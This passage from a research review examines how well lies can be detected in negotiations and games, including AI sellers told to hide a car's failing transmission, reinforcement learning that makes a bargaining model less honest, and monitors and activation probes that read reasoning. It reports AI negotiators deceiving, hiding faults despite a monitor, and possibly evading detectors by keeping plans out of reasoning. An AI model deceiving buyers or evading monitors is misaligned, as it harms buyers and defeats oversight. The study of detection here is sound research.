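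Omissions should be especially hard to detect, because the missing fact is not in the transcript. The evidence from WOLF is contradictory. Agarwal and colleagues write that omissions often slip by while invented claims attract attention, but their own table shows the opposite:

| Speaker's description of the statement | Average share of observers who flagged it |
|---|---|
| Truthful | 51% |
| Omission | 58% |
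| Distortion | 36% |
| Misdirection | 46% |
| Fabrication | 40% |

If the table is right, AI players distrusted truthful statements more than fabricated ones. They may have flagged omissions more often because everyone in Werewolf knows that some players are hiding their roles, while a car buyer has no such warning about a faulty engine. Research on human lies offers little help, since nearly two-thirds of the reports that Loconte and colleagues reviewed dealt with fabrication.

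A detector can also copy the suspicions of the players in the transcript. In one of Kao and colleagues' games, GPT-4-Turbo named Ronny, a bystander, as mafia, partly because several other players had voted against him. In another guess, it treated Elliot as suspicious because he had accused and voted against River, who was in the mafia. Mafia members rarely vote against each other, so Elliot's vote should have counted in his favour. In a negotiation, a detector that makes this mistake might flag a seller just because the buyer keeps expressing doubt.

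Language models sometimes flag a lie correctly for a poor reason. In a Diplomacy conversation, France told England that Germany had offered to send a fleet to the North Sea if France left Munich. GPT-4 correctly identified this as a possible lie because Germany's fleet had tried to go to Belgium instead. But the orders could not show what Germany had told France. Germany might have made the offer and not kept it, or dropped it because France stayed in Munich. A user who checks only whether the flag was correct would miss this flaw in the reasoning, which would also produce false alarms.

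### Why a player is easier to name than a false sentence

A model that names hidden players has an advantage over one that picks out lies, because the number of hidden players is given. In a group of ten with two mafia members, two random names include at least one of them 38% of the time. A random guess at which message is a lie is right only 5% of the time when 5% of messages are lies.

The model can also combine weak evidence from everything a player says. Suppose it scores single messages with an AUC of 0.56, about as well as the AI players in WOLF. If a player sends 20 messages, and their scores are independent and normally distributed, averaging them would raise the AUC for identifying the player to about 0.75. The gain would be smaller in practice because the evidence in real messages overlaps. Still, Kao and colleagues' detector named at least one mafia member in 31% of AI games after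 the first day and in 69% after the third. Averaging would not help the model decide which of the 20 messages was false.

A deceptive speaker may not say anything false. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had Llama 3.2 agents play 1,100 games of Among Us, in which impostors hide among a crew. Google's Gemini model then sorted the agents' statements by type of deception, classing 91% as vague or noncommittal and 2% as false. The scheme had no category for truthful statements, so many of the vague ones may have been honest. Even so, the impostors seem to have relied much more on vague remarks, such as saying they were nearby but didn't really see what happened, than on claims that anyone could refute.

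Votes and eliminations also help identify a player, even when they give no evidence about a particular message. None of these studies tested the same model on both tasks using the same games, so it isn't known how much harder it is to find the false sentence than to identify the player.

The difference matters in bargaining because a buyer usually faces one seller, with no group to compare and no rule that somebody must be lying. A buyer told that the seller seems deceptive might walk away, but would not know whether to have the engine inspected, ask for proof of the rival offer or hold out for a lower price.

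## Detecting falsehoods told by AI negotiators

AI negotiators, like human ones, sometimes invent things such as a rival offer. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models bargain over a house and compared them with people who had negotiated over the same house in an earlier experiment. The asking price was $240,000. The seller privately valued the house at $225,000 and the buyer at $235,000. Each model played both sides in 100 negotiations, and a larger model labelled the tactics in each turn.

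o4-mini made up an alternative to the deal 7% of the time, compared with 5% for GPT-4.1-nano and 3% for people. Shah and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentages of turns or of negotiations, and gaps this small could easily be due to chance. Invented alternatives became more common when the instructions left out the description of the house and the prices of similar houses nearby. A model with no facts to argue from may be more likely to make some up, but Shah and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

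These models were not skilled deceivers. As sellers, three of the four often revealed their lowest price early on, against their instructions.

### Training a negotiator for profit

*Used Car Salesbots?* tested newer models and measured honesty more directly. In its experiments, two AI agents bargain over an everyday item such as a bag of rice. In each of up to six rounds, both send a message and a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so both can gain from a deal. In some negotiations, one agent knows both limits, while the other knows only its own limit and a range for the other's.

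GPT-5.2, the judge that was given both limits, gave each transcript two scores. Honesty measured how truthful the informed agent was about its own limit, and credulity measured how readily the uninformed agent accepted claims it could not check.

| Score | Honesty | Credulity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Lies outright | Ignores the other side's claims |
| 1 | Misleads without saying anything false | Listens but is sceptical |
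| 2 | Holds back information without lying | Weighs claims critically |
| 3 | Is open while pursuing its own interest | Mostly trusts and rarely pushes back |
| 4 | Helps fully, even at its own expense | Trusts fully, even at its own expense |

All five models behaved similarly, with informed agents averaging 1.0 to 1.3 for honesty and uninformed agents averaging 2.2 to 2.7 for credulity. The first judge, GPT-5.2, rarely gave an honesty score of 0, so it rated the agents as mostly misleading or withholding information rather than lying. A second judge, GLM 5.2, gave more zeros. The two judges ranked the experiments almost identically but used different thresholds for separating lies from misleading truths.

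Deception did not win the informed agents the larger share of the available gains. Uninformed buyers took 58% to 70%, and uninformed sellers took 62% to 68%. Agents that didn't know the other side's limit usually opened with a price beyond it, while informed agents conceded too much. A lie detector would have been little help to a buyer facing one of these models.

That changed when the researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to bargain for profit. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. Here the reward was the agent's share of the gains, or zero if there was no deal, and it did not favour deception. Training the model as a seller lowered its honesty score by up to 0.72 points. It also raised prices by 35% to 47% of the gap between the two limits, which is 35 to 47 cents if the limits are $1 and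 $2. Training it as a buyer lowered honesty by 0.35 points and moved prices about as far the other way.

With one of the two training methods, the average price against a trained seller exceeded the buyer's limit, so buyers lost money. A program could have prevented this without detecting lies, by blocking any price above the limit stated in the buyer's instructions.

Honesty also fell when the researchers tested the trained model on more expensive goods. But they trained only one small model, with its written reasoning switched off, and it is unclear how much of the drop came from false or misleading words. In one example from *Used Car Salesbots?*, the model sent almost the same bland pleasantries before and after training, while its price demands moved past the other side's limit. GPT-5.2 read the prices along with the messages, so tougher bargaining may explain part of the lower scores,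 even though a high asking price isn't a lie.

The messages did have some effect. When the researchers removed them and left only the prices, a trained buyer's price advantage fell from 22% of the gap to 1%. Trained sellers kept their price advantage but closed only 2.5% of their deals, compared with 63% with messages.

### What the messages alone reveal

A false message from an AI negotiator can have exactly the same wording as a true one, just as a person's can. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, some buyers were told about several similar houses at about the same price, while others were told that this seller was their only option. A buyer in either group could write, "I can get a similar house for the same money," but the statement would be true only in the first group.

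AI negotiators' lies might differ in style from their true statements, as human lies do slightly, though not necessarily in the same ways. Direct evidence from bargaining messages is scarce. The closest evidence comes from *The Point of No Return*, which looked for telltale words in the reasoning a model writes for itself before it answers.

The researchers trained a classifier on single words and word pairs to recognise the point in the reasoning where a model decides to deceive. They trained it on four settings and tested it on a fifth. Its AUC was at most 0.544 for any of four models, little better than guessing. The vocabulary depended on the task. Models wrote "conceal" and "revealing" when selling a car, and "claim" and "offer" when negotiating a salary.

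Word cues detect deception poorly even in reasoning that openly discusses concealment, so they are unlikely to work better in a polished message to a buyer. The test doesn't rule out useful cues within a narrow setting, such as one model selling one kind of product. But a buyer would need many labelled messages from that model to find them, and the seller could change the model's style by adding a line to its instructions.

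A language model that reads the transcript can look for evasions and contradictions, as it can with a human seller, but it doesn't know the seller's private facts. Those facts are in an AI seller's instructions and often in its reasoning, so anyone who can read these has a better chance of detecting a falsehood.

### Checking the seller's reasoning against its messages

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026) tested this in a used-car sale. An AI seller offered a 2016 Nissan Altima for $12,600 to an AI buyer, which knew the mileage and a price guide's estimate of $10,990 to $12,540. Only the seller knew that the transmission was starting to fail and would probably need replacing within three to six months, at a cost of about $6,000. Its instructions were to hide this.

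A third model compared each of the seller's messages with the seller's written reasoning. This monitor was a version of Qwen with only two billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), and it had no memory of earlier turns. If it found that a message hid or contradicted something important, it sent the buyer an alert with a short explanation before the buyer's next turn.

In one alert, the monitor quoted the seller's private remark that "the shudder is temporarily masked and not documented". The seller had just told the buyer that the car ran perfectly. A buyer who reads such an alert learns about both the fault and the deception.

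Coffey and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each combination of buyer, seller and monitor setting. They checked 60 of the alerts by hand, 20 for each seller model, and judged 50 correct. The last column below is each seller model's total number of alerts multiplied by the share of its checked alerts that were judged correct.

| Buyer | Seller | Alerts in 100 negotiations | Correct in the check | Estimated correct alerts |
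|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B | Qwen 2B | 179 | 13 of 20 | 116 |
| Qwen 2B | Qwen 235B | 108 | 18 of 20 | 97 |
| Qwen 27B | Qwen 235B | 103 | 18 of 20 | 93 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Kimi K2.6 | 96 | 19 of 20 | 91 |
| Qwen 235B | Qwen 235B | 83 | 18 of 20 | 75 |

The smallest AI seller triggered the most alerts, but many were false. It sometimes mixed up the buyer and seller roles, and the monitor flagged this as deception. After allowing for false alerts, the gap in alerts between small and large sellers is much smaller.

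The researchers suggest that larger models may hide their deception better, by writing reasoning too long or too subtle for a small monitor to follow. Their data can't confirm this, because they checked only messages that had triggered an alert. They didn't count the deceptive messages that the monitor missed, so its recall is unknown. A seller could send up to five messages in a negotiation, and most pairings produced about one alert per negotiation, so the monitor could have missed many deceptive messages.

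The precision of 83% also needs careful interpretation. Every seller in the experiment had a fault to hide and instructions to hide it, so even random alerts might often have been right. The experiment included no honest seller with a sound car, so it gives no false alarm rate for honest sellers. A marketplace would need to know that rate before sending alerts to its customers.

### What AI buyers did with the alerts

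The alerts made buyers walk away more often in every pairing that Coffey and colleagues ran both with and without the monitor. The largest change came when a 27-billion-parameter buyer faced the 235-billion-parameter seller, where the share of negotiations ending without a deal rose from about 8% to 41%. With 100 negotiations in each condition, a difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

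Many of the warned buyers still bought the car. The two-billion-parameter buyer did so in more than half of its negotiations with the large seller. If a sound car is worth $10,990 to $12,540, one that needs a $6,000 repair is worth roughly $5,000 to $6,500. Prices tended to be lower with the monitor than without it, but many deals still closed well above that range. Even in the pairing where buyers walked away most often, with the 235-billion-parameter model on both sides, about 13% of negotiations ended in a bad deal for the buyer.

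An alert is therefore of limited use to a weak negotiator. A better buyer would have subtracted the cost of the repair from its offer, or refused to go on without an inspection. The experiment didn't test this, but an AI buyer's instructions could include a rule such as never paying more than the price guide's figure minus the cost of any fault mentioned in an alert.

The study also didn't separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the information in it. Buyers might have walked away because they learned that the seller was deceiving them, or because they learned about the transmission. The researchers could have tested this by sending some buyers a warning with no explanation. The difference matters in practice because a seller's firm might accept a system that warns buyers of deception but object to one that passes on the seller's private reasoning, which could also reveal the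 firm's lowest price.

### When the seller knows about the monitor

In another condition, Coffey and colleagues told the large seller model that a third party might review its reasoning and messages as it negotiated. The buyer was again the 27-billion-parameter model.

| | Seller not told | Seller told |
|---|---|---|
| Deals | 59 | 44 |
| Walk-aways | 41 | 56 |
| Alerts | 103 | 109 |

Telling the seller did not stop it from hiding the fault. The small rise in alerts could easily be due to chance, and the fall in deals is only just large enough to be hard to explain by chance. Some sellers disobeyed their instructions and admitted to lying when they could find no other way to close the sale, which may have put some buyers off.

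These sellers had direct orders to conceal the fault, so the result is weak evidence about sellers that can choose whether to disclose it. Those sellers might respond to a monitor by becoming more honest, or by keeping their plans out of their reasoning.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning works only as long as the model writes down its plans. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the visible reasoning of frontier models is becoming less informative.

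### Finding the point where a model settles on deceiving

*The Point of No Return* looks more closely at how deception develops in written reasoning. Two of its five settings involve bargaining. One is the car sale, in which an AI seller discloses or conceals each known fault. In the other, a job candidate receives a written offer and can accept it, reject it, or reject it while claiming a better offer elsewhere, which counts as deception.

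The seller is never instructed to deceive, but its instructions list deception among the available actions. A seller that has to pick between "disclose" and "conceal" may well deceive more often than one that just writes a reply.

The researchers looked for the turning point by cutting the reasoning off after a given sentence and having the model finish it 50 times. The share of deceptive endings estimates how likely the model was to deceive from that point. Suppose 15 of 50 endings are deceptive after the tenth sentence and 40 of 50 after the eleventh. The rate jumps from 30% to 80%, so the reasoning probably turned towards deception in the eleventh sentence. The researchers counted any rise of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring sentences as a turning point.

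Human reviewers could also see these points. When they read the reasoning up to the sentence before the jump, a majority predicted deception in 26% of cases. When they also read the next sentence, a majority did so in 79%. The cases came from the whole study, and all ended in deception.

Many deceptive answers had no clear turning point, however. The table gives the share that did in the two bargaining settings.

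| Model | Car seller | Job candidate |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 78% | 4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 42% | 58% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 28% | 2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 15% | 7% |

In the remaining cases, the model may have leaned towards deception from its first sentence or drifted there gradually. The researchers also tested only about 14 or 15 points in each piece of reasoning, so they may have missed some jumps. Either way, a monitor that looks for one incriminating sentence would often fail to find it.

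When there is a turning point, it tends to come around the middle of the car seller's reasoning and later in the job candidate's. An operator who spotted it in time could stop the model and have it rewrite that sentence before the buyer received anything, but this would require a detector that works from the reasoning so far.

The word-based classifier was almost useless for this, but classifiers that used the model's internal activity did better, with AUCs between 0.645 and 0.714 on settings left out of their training. Adding measurements of which earlier words the model was drawing on raised the best result to 0.755. These figures are averages over all five settings, which also include a card game, a maze and investment advice, so accuracy in bargaining could be higher or lower. At this accuracy, a detector would still raise many false alarms, because most sentences in the reasoning are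 not turning points.

### How an activation probe works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every word, or piece of a word, as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the model is stating something it believes to be false.

The simplest probe is a logistic regression that uses activations instead of word counts. For a model with 4,096 activations per layer, it learns one weight per activation and a starting value, or 4,097 values per layer. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained such probes on six layers and averaged the results. They also built larger probes, with up to about eight million learned values, that combine activations from many words and layers.

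They often added a question to the end of the conversation, such as "Did you respond truthfully?" The probe then scored the model's activity twice, once with the answer "Yes" filled in and once with "No":

contrast = probability of a falsehood after "Yes" − probability of a falsehood after "No"

If the seller has just lied, "Yes" is another lie and "No" is an admission. The probe might score "Yes" at 0.8 and "No" at 0.3, for a contrast of 0.5. If the seller was honest, "Yes" is true and "No" is false, so the contrast should be negative. Taking the difference cancels out anything that raises both scores equally, such as a general tendency for the probe to give sales talk high scores.

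### Training probes on bargaining messages

Hollinsworth and colleagues included messages from AI bargaining games in their probes' training data. In these games, a seller and a buyer negotiate for up to eight rounds over a used item in good, flawed or bad condition, and only the seller knows which. Each side also has private information about its price limit, how urgently it wants a deal and its other options.

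A message counts as false if it makes a definite claim that contradicts the speaker's private facts or the earlier conversation. For example, the speaker might invent a rival buyer, make up a deadline or deny a known defect. Vague, hedged or subjective claims don't count.

One seller was offering a laptop that its owner had used for heavy graphics work, often running hot for whole days. When the buyer asked about flaws, the seller's reasoning began with the need to answer "without revealing the flaws". The seller's message admitted minor cosmetic wear and heavy use but claimed there were "no overheating issues". It also cited the $2,100 market price of similar laptops in good condition. The price was accurate, but this laptop was not in good condition, so quoting the price was a palter. The labels would not have covered the palter on its own.

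These labels don't train a probe to flag messages that mislead without lying. This is a serious gap for bargaining, because the agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* scored close to the level for such messages.

The bargaining data could also teach a probe a shortcut. False and other messages are equally common overall, but not within each role:

| | False | Not false | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's messages | 2,661 | 1,510 | 64% |
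| Buyer's messages | 816 | 1,967 | 29% |

A program that flagged every message from a seller would catch 77% of the falsehoods, with a false alarm rate of 43%. Its AUC would be about 0.67, even though it used only the speaker's role. To show that a probe detects more than the role, researchers would have to measure its accuracy on sellers and buyers separately.

The messages are probably also easier to classify than those in a real negotiation, because several language models had to agree on a label before a message entered the dataset, which would have removed many borderline cases. Bargaining makes up only about 4% of the training data, and the main tests in *Telling FIBS* cover other tasks, so a car buyer can't judge from the high scores on those tests how well a probe would work on an AI seller.

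It is also unclear how much a probe would add in a case like the laptop. The seller's instructions mentioned the overheating, and anyone able to read its activations could probably read its instructions as well. A language model could then compare the instructions with the message, although running a probe on every message would take much less compute. A probe could also help when the seller has information that isn't in its instructions, such as a well-known defect in the product.

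### Who could run the check

A buyer normally receives the AI seller's messages and nothing else. The table shows who would usually have access to more.

| Party | Written reasoning | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | No | No |
| Seller's firm, renting a closed model | Depends on the developer | No |
| Seller's firm, running an open model | Yes | Yes |
| Developer that runs the model for the seller | Yes | Yes |
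| Marketplace that only passes on messages | No | No |
| Marketplace that runs open models for sellers | Yes | Yes |

Coffey and colleagues chose to monitor reasoning partly because a probe needs separate training for each model, and outsiders cannot use one on a model whose developer keeps its internal workings closed.

The seller's firm is often best placed to check its AI negotiator for lies, but it has the least reason to tell the buyer the result. It might still run a check to protect itself. A dealer who has told an AI seller to be honest could use a monitor to catch the lies that training for profit seems to encourage, before a customer complains or sues. The monitor could block those messages, so the buyer would not need an alert.

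An AI developer has less at stake in any single sale than the seller using its model, but that seller is its customer. To monitor negotiations, the developer would also have to decide what counts as deception in thousands of different businesses. For example, refusing to state a lowest price is normal bargaining, and a monitor that treated it as concealment would make the model useless as a negotiator.

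A marketplace has a clearer interest in protecting buyers, since it loses business if they stop trusting its sellers. It could require sellers to use AI negotiators that run on its own systems, where it would check each message and show the buyer only a verdict. That would keep the seller's price limit private. But the buyer would have to trust the marketplace's verdict, and the Nissan experiment suggests that some AI buyers would not know what to do with a verdict alone.

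Comparing an AI negotiator's reasoning with its messages, or probing its internal activations, can expose a false statement only if the AI knows it is false. A dealer who wants to hide a failing transmission that needs a $6,000 repair can leave it out of the instructions and tell the AI that the car is in perfect order. The AI would then repeat the claim to the buyer in good faith, so its reasoning would match its messages and a probe should find nothing.

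## Accuracy outside the original training setting

Researchers usually train a detector on part of a dataset and test it on the rest, so the training and test messages come from the same kind of people, discussing the same things under the same rules. A used-car buyer would use the detector on a stranger who has real money at stake and may tell lies that don't appear in the dataset. Testing on a different dataset is closer to this situation, and detectors trained on people's writing have mostly done badly on such tests.

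### A classifier that learns the seller

Suppose researchers label 100 messages from each of four car sellers. Ann and Bob each lie in 80 of their messages, and Carla and Dev each lie in 20. All four also have writing habits unrelated to lying. For example, Ann signs off with "cheers", and Carla often uses exclamation marks.

Suppose two sellers, Ann and Bob, lie in most of their messages, while two others, Carla and Dev, rarely lie. If the training and test data both include all four sellers, a classifier can reach 80% accuracy by recognising each seller's writing habits and flagging everything from Ann and Bob. If researchers instead train it on Ann and Carla and test it on Bob and Dev, those habits no longer help and accuracy drops to about 50%. Only the second split shows that the classifier learned nothing about lying. Splitting Diplomacy messages by game provides the same check, as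 long as no player appears in both the training and test sets.

Testing on sellers who were absent from training doesn't expose every false cue. If sellers lie mostly about engines and tell the truth about tyres, a classifier can flag the word "engine" and still do well on new sellers. To detect this, researchers have to test on topics absent from training. Neither test detects a classifier that flags whoever is selling, a shortcut that the bargaining messages in *Telling FIBS* allow.

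*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, uses the term "shortcut learning" for relying on rules that work on the test data but fail when the data changes. One of its checks is to train a classifier on background information without the text. In a negotiation dataset, this might be the speaker's role and the message's position in the conversation. If that classifier does well, the dataset needs a closer look before anyone trusts a detector trained on it.

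### Transfer between five kinds of text

In *Improving Cross-domain, Cross-lingual and Multi-modal Deception Detection*, Panda and Levitan (2022) trained BERT on each of five datasets and tested each resulting model on all five. The datasets contained news articles, single-sentence truths and lies on any subject, short essays on subjects such as abortion, hotel reviews, and statements by politicians. The table gives accuracy in percent.

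| Trained on | News | Sentences | Essays | Hotel reviews | Politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 79 | 52 | 50 | 57 | 62 |
| Sentences | 47 | 64 | 40 | 48 | 58 |
| Essays | 57 | 50 | 61 | 46 | 50 |
| Hotel reviews | 52 | 50 | 55 | 91 | 45 |
| Politicians | 50 | 50 | 50 | 51 | 67 |

The first four test sets are half truthful and half deceptive, so guessing would get 50%. BERT's average accuracy on these four was 50.3% when it had trained on a different dataset. The best transfer result in the table is 62%, from news to politicians, but flagging every statement as deceptive would have scored about 65%, since about that share of the politicians' statements counted as deceptive. The worst result, 40%, comes from a test of only 80 essays and may be due to chance.

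A classifier can reach 91% accuracy on the hotel reviews without learning much about deception. The truthful reviews came from TripAdvisor, while the deceptive ones came from people paid to praise hotels they had never visited, so a classifier could succeed by distinguishing guests from paid writers. *Deception Detection Within and Across Domains* (Panda and Levitan, 2023) also cites work by Fornaciari and colleagues in which classifiers trained on commissioned fake reviews did not generalize to real-world fake reviews.

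Adding some labelled examples from the new setting can greatly improve accuracy. When Panda and Levitan added about 420 hotel reviews, a third of the hotel training set, to the news articles used for training, accuracy on hotel reviews rose from 57% to 83%. The news articles may have contributed nothing, because when all the hotel training reviews were used, accuracy was 87% with the news articles and 91% without them. A company that wants to detect lies in its own negotiations would therefore probably need labelled messages from them, which are the hardest data to get.

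Training on all five datasets combined didn't produce a more general detector either. Accuracy on every test set was lower than with training on the matching dataset alone, and on hotel reviews it fell from 91% to 72%. The politicians' statements made up more than half of the combined training data, so a more even mixture might have done better.

Transfer between languages worked better. A multilingual version of BERT trained on English tweets about COVID-19 reached an F1 of 0.81 on Bulgarian tweets, compared with 0.84 for one trained on Bulgarian tweets. In Arabic, the scores were 0.67 and 0.74. However, annotators judged whether a tweet contained false information or could do harm, among other questions, and not what its author believed. The topic and the labelling questions also stayed the same across languages, whereas both would change between a board game and a car sale.

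### Fourteen datasets and no common cue

Velutharambath and Klinger ran a larger version of this test for *UNIDECOR*. They trained RoBERTa on each of 14 English datasets and tested it on the others. Most classifiers did better on the dataset they were trained on, and transfer worked best between similar datasets.

Even the successful transfers may be no better than flagging every review as deceptive. A classifier trained on another set of reviews and tested on the hotel reviews reached an F1 of 0.66 for detecting lies. Half of the hotel reviews are deceptive, so flagging all of them would score 0.67. Training on the hotel reviews and testing on the other set gave 0.76, but this score is hard to judge because the paper gives inconsistent figures for the share of deceptive reviews in that set. Flagging everything would score 0.46 if the share is 30%, as in the paper's table, but 0.82 if it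 is 70%, as in its text.

The Diplomacy results are even less informative. RoBERTa labeled every message truthful, which gave it 95% accuracy but an F1 score of zero on lies. It therefore had no lie-detection ability that could transfer to another dataset.

Velutharambath and Klinger also found no language cue that worked consistently across the datasets. In the hotel reviews, deceptive writers used "I" more than truthful ones (a correlation of 0.33), but in one set of book reviews, truthful writers used it more (0.39). A classifier that learned this cue from one set of reviews would apply it in the wrong direction on the other. Cues from ultimatum games also conflict, even though those experiments are much more similar to each other.

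### What if the earlier successes were flaws in the data?

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) argue in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* that high scores in earlier research came largely from how researchers collected the data. To test this, they designed a task in which the writer, topic and facts would not reveal whether a text was labelled deceptive.

Each participant saw ten statements in five opposing pairs, such as "Camels store fat in their humps" and "Camels store water in their humps". They picked the statement they believed most strongly, confirmed it and explained why. They then wrote one argument for that statement and one for its opposite, in random order. The researchers promised a bonus for convincing arguments and said the texts would appear in a public forum. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, even if it was factually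 correct.

Recognising the writer would not help a classifier, because everyone wrote one truthful and one deceptive text. Knowing the facts would not reliably help either, since someone who wrongly believes that camels store water is being deceptive when they argue that camels store fat. Participants stated their beliefs before writing because arguing for a position can change what a person believes. An earlier German version asked about beliefs only afterwards.

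None of about 60 language measures had a statistically significant correlation with deception in the 804 English texts. On topics left out of training, the classifiers and prompted language models were right 47% to 53% of the time. That test had only 150 texts, so it can't rule out a weak cue that would allow 55% or even 60% accuracy. The German results were similarly poor.

The same methods did much better on an older dataset in which people wrote for or against their own opinions on issues such as euthanasia. BERT reached 78% there, also on topics it had not trained on. Velutharambath and colleagues suspect that it relied on regularities peculiar to that dataset, but because it succeeded on a new topic, it must have learned more than the vocabulary of one debate. Truthful writers wrote longer texts and used "I" more than deceptive ones. These differences could be real signs of lying about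 one's own opinions, at least among people who aren't trying very hard.

The newer task also rewarded writers for being persuasive, whereas writers in the older dataset were not asked to be. Velutharambath and colleagues suggest that a good argument may read the same whether or not its author believes it. If they are right, lies will be harder to detect in negotiations, where both sides are trying to persuade.

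However, the camel task is a poor model of a car sale in other ways. The writers risked nothing, nobody questioned them, and they argued about public facts. A seller who hides a failing transmission has to answer a buyer's questions about a fault that only the seller knows about. Writing the opposite argument on instruction is closer to a debating exercise than to a lie. The results are therefore strong evidence against a universal style of deceptive writing, but weaker evidence that a detector can't find contradictions or evasions in a long negotiation.

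### Evidence for better transfer

Shahriar, Mukherjee and Gnawali (2021) are more optimistic. In *A Domain-Independent Holistic Approach to Deception Detection*, they reported an overall accuracy of 93% across material such as fake news, rumours and spam, and suggested that deceptive text may share a universal pattern. They meant their training to be independent of any one domain, but a classifier trained on a mixture of datasets can learn a separate shortcut for each. A high average on the mixture is therefore weaker evidence of a universal pattern than a high score on a kind of text left out of training.

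Loconte and colleagues want researchers to fine-tune one large language model on all available deception datasets and then adapt it to each new setting. They hope it would learn cues that hold across topics, languages and forms of deception. Panda and Levitan's disappointing results from combined training are evidence against this, but their study used five datasets and a small model. Even if the large model never worked well without adaptation, it could let a company label fewer messages.

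*DeceptionX* (2026) trained a model on two of three video datasets and tested it on the third. The model beat specialised detectors in most of these tests. It uses images and sound as well as words, so the result may not hold for a buyer who has only a chat transcript.

The best transfer results come from AI speakers. *Rift* (2026) trained activation probes on false statements about one subject, such as geography, and tested them on other subjects, such as science. All six transfers had a perfect AUC of 1.000. However, the paper warns that the probes may have recognised the prompt template used to produce the lies, which was the same for every subject. A stricter test would be to train the probes on lies produced one way and test them on lies produced another way.

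*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) changed the dataset as well as the subject. Detectors applied to a second dataset worked reasonably well for Llama models, although they raised more false alarms than detectors trained on that dataset. But for Qwen models, detectors set to catch 90% of lies flagged more than 30% of truthful answers.

These results are still much better than Panda and Levitan's near-chance transfers. A plausible reason is that a probe learns from the internal activity of one model, which may represent false statements on different subjects in similar ways, while a word-based classifier has to find patterns that many different people share.

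### Negotiation settings that nobody has compared

No published study appears to have trained a detector on board-game negotiations and tested it on laboratory bargaining or real sales, or done the reverse. *UNIDECOR* includes only one negotiation game, Diplomacy, and no laboratory bargaining or sales conversations.

Two other experiments come closer to testing whether a detector trained on one kind of bargaining works on another, but neither does so. Wongkamjan and colleagues tried CTRL-D on Diplomacy games from another website, and its precision fell, but the game was the same. *The Point of No Return* left a car sale and a salary negotiation out of training, but its averages also cover a card game and a maze, so they don't measure transfer between kinds of bargaining.

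A fair test would also have to label lies the same way in both settings. Suppose a detector is trained on Diplomacy messages that the players themselves marked as truthful or deceptive, then tested on car sale negotiations labelled by comparing sellers' claims with private facts. If accuracy falls, the cause could be the new setting or the new definition of a lie.

A change in the base rate causes a similar problem. When lies are rarer, precision falls even if the detector is just as good at telling them from truths. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* separates the two effects by measuring how much of a drop comes from the changed mix of true and false items. Researchers comparing negotiations could do the same or report AUC.

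A useful first experiment would be a car sale with the same hidden fault, conducted once by people and once by AI negotiators. Researchers could train a detector on each version and test it on the other. They would know the private facts in both, so they could label deception the same way. The experiment would not measure how a detector performs on a real marketplace, but it would be a cheap way to find out whether anything learned from one version transfers to the other.

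### When the speaker adapts

A detector can also become less accurate in the setting it was built for when the people it judges learn what it looks for. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere (2025) found in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* that machine accuracy fell to 51%, about chance, on false stories that a language model had reworded to suit the detector. People can also reword text to suit a detector. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), their changes kept the text valid more often than automated changes did.

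Accuracy measured on unsuspecting speakers may not last once a detector is in wide use. An AI negotiator could adapt without anyone intending it. If a marketplace blocks flagged messages and a firm trains its negotiator for profit, the training will favour wording that the detector doesn't flag, whether or not the claims become truer. The marketplace can keep its detector secret and retest it on recent messages, but sellers will still see which messages it blocks. In Coffey and colleagues' car sale, an AI seller that was told about a monitor still hid a fault, though it had been instructed to hide it.

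Some cues cost a deceptive seller much more to change than others:

| Cue | Cost to a deceptive seller of changing it |
|---|---|
| Pronouns, length and tone | Almost nothing |
| Amount of detail | Little, unless the buyer checks the details |
| Price | Money on this sale |
| Allowing an independent inspection | The buyer may discover the fault |
| Guaranteeing repairs | The cost of the repair |
| Record of past deliveries | Months of keeping promises |

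According to one theory that Velutharambath and colleagues describe, liars avoid details that others can check, because a false one could expose them. This deters a liar only if somebody might check, so detail may be a less useful cue in settings where nobody would. A detector that just counts names and dates would also count invented ones the same as real ones.

A repair guarantee is much harder to fake. Suppose a car's transmission would cost $6,000 to replace. A seller who thinks there is a 2% chance it will fail within six months can expect a six-month guarantee to cost $120, while a seller who knows it is about to fail can expect to pay nearly the full $6,000. A guarantee therefore helps the buyer tell the two sellers apart, even if both know the buyer is looking for one. If the deceptive seller offers one anyway, the buyer gets the repair paid for, provided the guarantee is in an enforceable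 contract and the seller has the money.

CTRL-D uses both payoffs and wording as cues. To make a proposal look less like a trap, a player may have to accept a smaller gain from betrayal, but they can reword the message without giving up any of that gain.

The absence of costly cues can also count against honest people. A private seller with a sound car may refuse to guarantee it because an unexpected $6,000 bill would be ruinous, and a new supplier has no delivery record to show. A refusal is therefore much weaker evidence of deception than a guarantee is of honesty.

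## False alarms and how people respond to warnings

A buyer who receives a flag has to judge how likely it is to be right and then decide what to do about it.

### From false alarm rate to precision

Three numbers determine precision: the base rate b, the recall r and the false alarm rate f. Of N messages, bN are lies, and the detector flags brN of them. The other (1 − b)N messages are truthful, and it flags (1 − b)fN of those. Dividing the correct flags by all flags cancels N:

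precision = br ÷ (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 20% of truthful messages. For 1,000 messages, the results at two base rates are:

| | 5% are lies | 50% are lies |
|---|---|---|
| Lies flagged | 40 of 50 | 400 of 500 |
| Truthful messages flagged | 190 of 950 | 100 of 500 |
| Precision | 17% | 80% |
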